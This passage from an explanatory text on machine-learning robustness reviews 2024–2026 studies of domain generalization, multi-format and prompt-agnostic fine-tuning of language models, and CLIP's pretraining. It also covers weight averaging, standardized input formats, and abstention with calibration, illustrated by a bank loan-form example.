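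Newer training objectives have had more success on some tasks. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They conclude that eight specialized methods improve only marginally on ordinary training. This conclusion fits their results on recognizing sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%.

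Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates how well they work. On the motors, the eight methods averaged 73.2% accuracy, and one that was among the best on kitchen videos came last. Networks trained on data from the new conditions reached 99.9%, so lacking that data lowered accuracy by far more than any training objective recovered. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no objective significantly beat ordinary training overall, and the largest average gain was 0.8 points.

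### Several formats of the same question

Yudin's repaired model for modular addition worked only near the positions it had trained on, although its training data were far more varied than before. Researchers in two 2026 studies trained language models on similarly varied data.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks as a true/false, a fill-in and an open question, with three wordings per format. Human annotators judged that 92% of a sample of the rewrites kept the original answer. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and tested it on other questions. A question counted as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

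| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, the rest multiple choice | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

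Training used the same number of examples in the second and third rows, so the variety of formats caused the difference between them. Liu and colleagues measure robustness by taking the questions the model solves in at least one format and calculating the share it solves in all four. This share rose from 15.8% to 21.3% with full training. Guessing would get half the true/false questions right, so the denominator includes many questions the model can't really answer. The open questions the model solved make a better denominator. It also solved 45% of them in the other three formats before training and 57% after.

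All four test formats were in the full training set, so these gains don't show that the model would handle a fifth. The multiple-choice row is a closer test of transfer to new formats, because that training left out the other three. It raised accuracy by 5.5 points on multiple-choice questions but barely helped on the other formats: true/false accuracy rose by 1 point, open-question accuracy didn't change, and fill-in accuracy fell by 2 points. Training on three formats and testing on the fourth would show whether more varied training transfers better.

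The gains were also small on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, where full training raised accuracy by about one point on multiple-choice and open questions and by 0.1 on true/false. Using a larger model improved consistency more than the extra formats did. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the original study's questions in all four formats without fine-tuning and 31.1% with it.

### New wordings of unfamiliar tasks

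In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 48 datasets with several human-written instructions for each. Sadrieh then tested them on 11 datasets of other kinds, so neither the tasks nor their instructions had appeared in fine-tuning. Scores measured how much of the reference answer's word sequence appeared in the model's answer.

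Training on all the wordings together raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on one wording per dataset, so some of the benefit of variety carried over to new tasks and new wordings. The advantage was larger on familiar tasks with familiar wordings, which Sadrieh attributes largely to coverage. Models trained on several wordings also trained for several times as many steps, though initial tests suggested that longer training alone didn't help.

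Sadrieh measures the share of sensitivity to wording that average scores hide. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with one wording and 55 with another, but its results differ on 25 questions. The averages differ by only 5 points, so Sadrieh calculates the hidden share as 1 − 5/25, or 80%. This share averaged 54% across the real datasets, so dropping the worst wording would leave much of the sensitivity.

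Sadrieh also looked for a cause in training. Each wording of a question produces its own gradient, a list of changes to the model's parameters. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two wordings gave changes in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes. For each parameter, it then checks whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If four wordings give changes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, ordinary averaging gives 0.15 and Prompt-TIES gives 0.33.

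This method and a similar one roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question in the two small models, which supports the idea that conflicting gradients are one cause of the sensitivity. The advantage disappeared in the two larger models, where Sadrieh trained only small added matrices. Because the larger models differed from the small ones in both size and training method, the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A model can also be consistently wrong, as the Prompt-TIES model was on one of six questions that Sadrieh examined closely.

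An objective that directly penalized a model for changing its output when the wording changed was less reliable. It gave the best results on one of the four models but did worse than training on a single wording on two others. It made the two Llama models' outputs more alike across wordings on familiar tasks, but not on unseen ones. Even with these methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was 34% to 57% of a model's average score.

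### What CLIP learned from the web

Broad pretraining covers many more formats than anyone could write by hand. The best-studied example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned web images to give each image and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

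One version of CLIP scored 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test, the same as a standard classifier trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the classifier fell to 25.2% and CLIP only to 60.2%. CLIP differed from the classifier in its data, training method and use of captions, so any of these could explain its smaller drop. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from 2022 that identified the diversity of the data as critical. Adding captions to the training on ImageNet pictures did not reproduce CLIP's robustness.

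This led to a dispute over what CLIP had learned from its training data. The web is full of sketches, so CLIP may have trained on the same kinds of images it was tested on. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images that most resembled the test images and retrained the model. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near copies can't explain most of CLIP's success. In 2025 the same group trained CLIP models without drawings and other renditions, and accuracy on such pictures fell substantially. Much of CLIP's skill with sketches therefore comes from training on other sketches, even if they aren't near copies of the test images.

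Teterwak and colleagues measured how closely CLIP-style models matched each test image to its correct label before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other domains, the models' accuracy was almost perfect on the best-matched images and close to zero on the worst-matched. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images predicted accuracy much less well.

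The term "out-of-pretraining" is too strong for the poorly matched images, because similar images may have been in the pretraining data. A low score shows only that the model had not learned to connect an image with its label. The score is also nearly the same as the pretrained model's own prediction, so the experiment mainly shows that fine-tuning on other domains seldom corrects the pretrained model's errors.

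### Fine-tuning without losing the benefit

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned correctly in pretraining, as it did with the check reader that returned the same date for every foreign check. To see how this happens in the toy model, suppose pretraining gives a weight of 0 to position and 0.4 to the label "Date:", and the position feature has the value 3. On a new layout, the true date scores 0.4 and the token in the old position scores 0, so the model picks the true date.

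The bank then fine-tunes the model on the old layout, where the target score for the date is 1. Position has the stronger signal, so its weight moves three times as far as the other weight. The position weight ends at 0.18 and the other at 0.46. The model fits the old layout perfectly, since 3 × 0.18 + 0.46 = 1. But on the new layout, the token in the old position scores 0.54 and the true date scores 0.46, so fine-tuning has introduced an error.

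Weight averaging combines the two versions of the model:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

With α at one half, the weights are 0.09 and 0.43. On the new layout, the true date scores 0.43 and the other token 0.27, so the model again picks the true date. On the old layout, the true date scores 0.70, up from 0.4 before fine-tuning. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues used this method on CLIP. It beat the accuracy of earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself.

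Averaging the weights of two versions of a large network tends to work when both share a starting point and fine-tuning has not moved them far apart, although it could in principle produce nonsense because the network's layers interact. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, whereas an ensemble runs several models and combines their outputs. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that ensembles and related methods often bring substantial gains where special objectives do not consistently beat ordinary training.

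Those objectives can even harm a pretrained model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that forcing CLIP to ignore differences between domains can make it lose much of what it learned in pretraining. The study compared fine-tuning methods on 33 datasets and found clear differences only on the less familiar ones, so a test on familiar images could miss the damage. Weight averaging is also limited, because it can only preserve what at least one of the averaged models has learned. All the methods Teterwak and colleagues tested, including some that average weights, did poorly on images that the model had not learned to match to their labels during pretraining.

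### One standard format

The bank can also leave the model unchanged and control its input. If applicants type their details into labelled fields on a website, redesigning the site does not affect the model, provided the fields keep their names and meanings.

Paper forms need a converter, which introduces its own errors. If it reads each of the three fields correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right on only about 91% of forms. The converter may also fail on a new layout, which would move the brittleness to an earlier step without removing it.

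The choice of standard format also matters. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered questions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The model, graph and question stayed the same, but changing how the graph was written as text changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task. Standardizing removes variation in format between inputs, but the model may still perform poorly on the chosen format, so the bank should test several formats before settling on one.

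### Sending doubtful cases to a clerk

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it handles itself. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applications on the current form and 1,000 on the redesigned one, with these invented results:

| Minimum confidence | Current form: accepted | Current form: wrong | New form: accepted | New form: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
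| None | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |
| 90% | 950 | 13 (1.4%) | 900 | 550 (61%) |
| 99% | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 700 | 420 (60%) |

On the current form, with the first cut-off, a clerk checks 50 cases and prevents 17 errors, about three checks per error prevented. Raising the cut-off to 99% adds another 150 checks but prevents only nine more errors, about 17 checks for each. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong decision is. On the new form, the same cut-offs hardly help, because the model assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

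Confidence can fail in this way because it is calculated from the same scores as the answer, and the calculation doesn't measure how unfamiliar the page is. In the toy model with amplified position, the wrong token scored 0.9 on a new layout and the true date scored 0.1. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the model first multiplies its scores by 10, the wrong token gets a probability of e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹), or 99.97%.

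Engineers can calibrate a model so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but the calibration holds only for the distribution they used. In the region with more defaulters, a model calibrated on data from its original region would still give job-changers a 31% chance of default, when the correct figure was 63%.

A separate detector can flag unfamiliar inputs. In the pneumonia study, a network distinguished two hospitals' X-rays almost perfectly, so software can detect such differences. However, that network had trained on images from both hospitals, while a detector for future loan application forms has no examples of them. The detector may also reject a harmless change, such as a new logo, and it would miss the rise in defaults because each application still looks normal.

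Dong and colleagues also tested how well models flagged their own errors and unfamiliar inputs. They found that some specialized methods raised accuracy but made the models worse at this flagging.

The bank can avoid relying on the model's confidence by using the model only on editions of the form it has passed tests on, much as Waymo runs its cars only on roads it has prepared them for. A clerk handles applications on any other edition. To approve a new edition, the bank could test the model on 300 applications. If the model makes no mistakes, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. The model can't process applications on that edition until it is approved, so the bank should run the test before sending the form out. The bank could also print an edition code on every page, which simple software can check before the model receives the scan.
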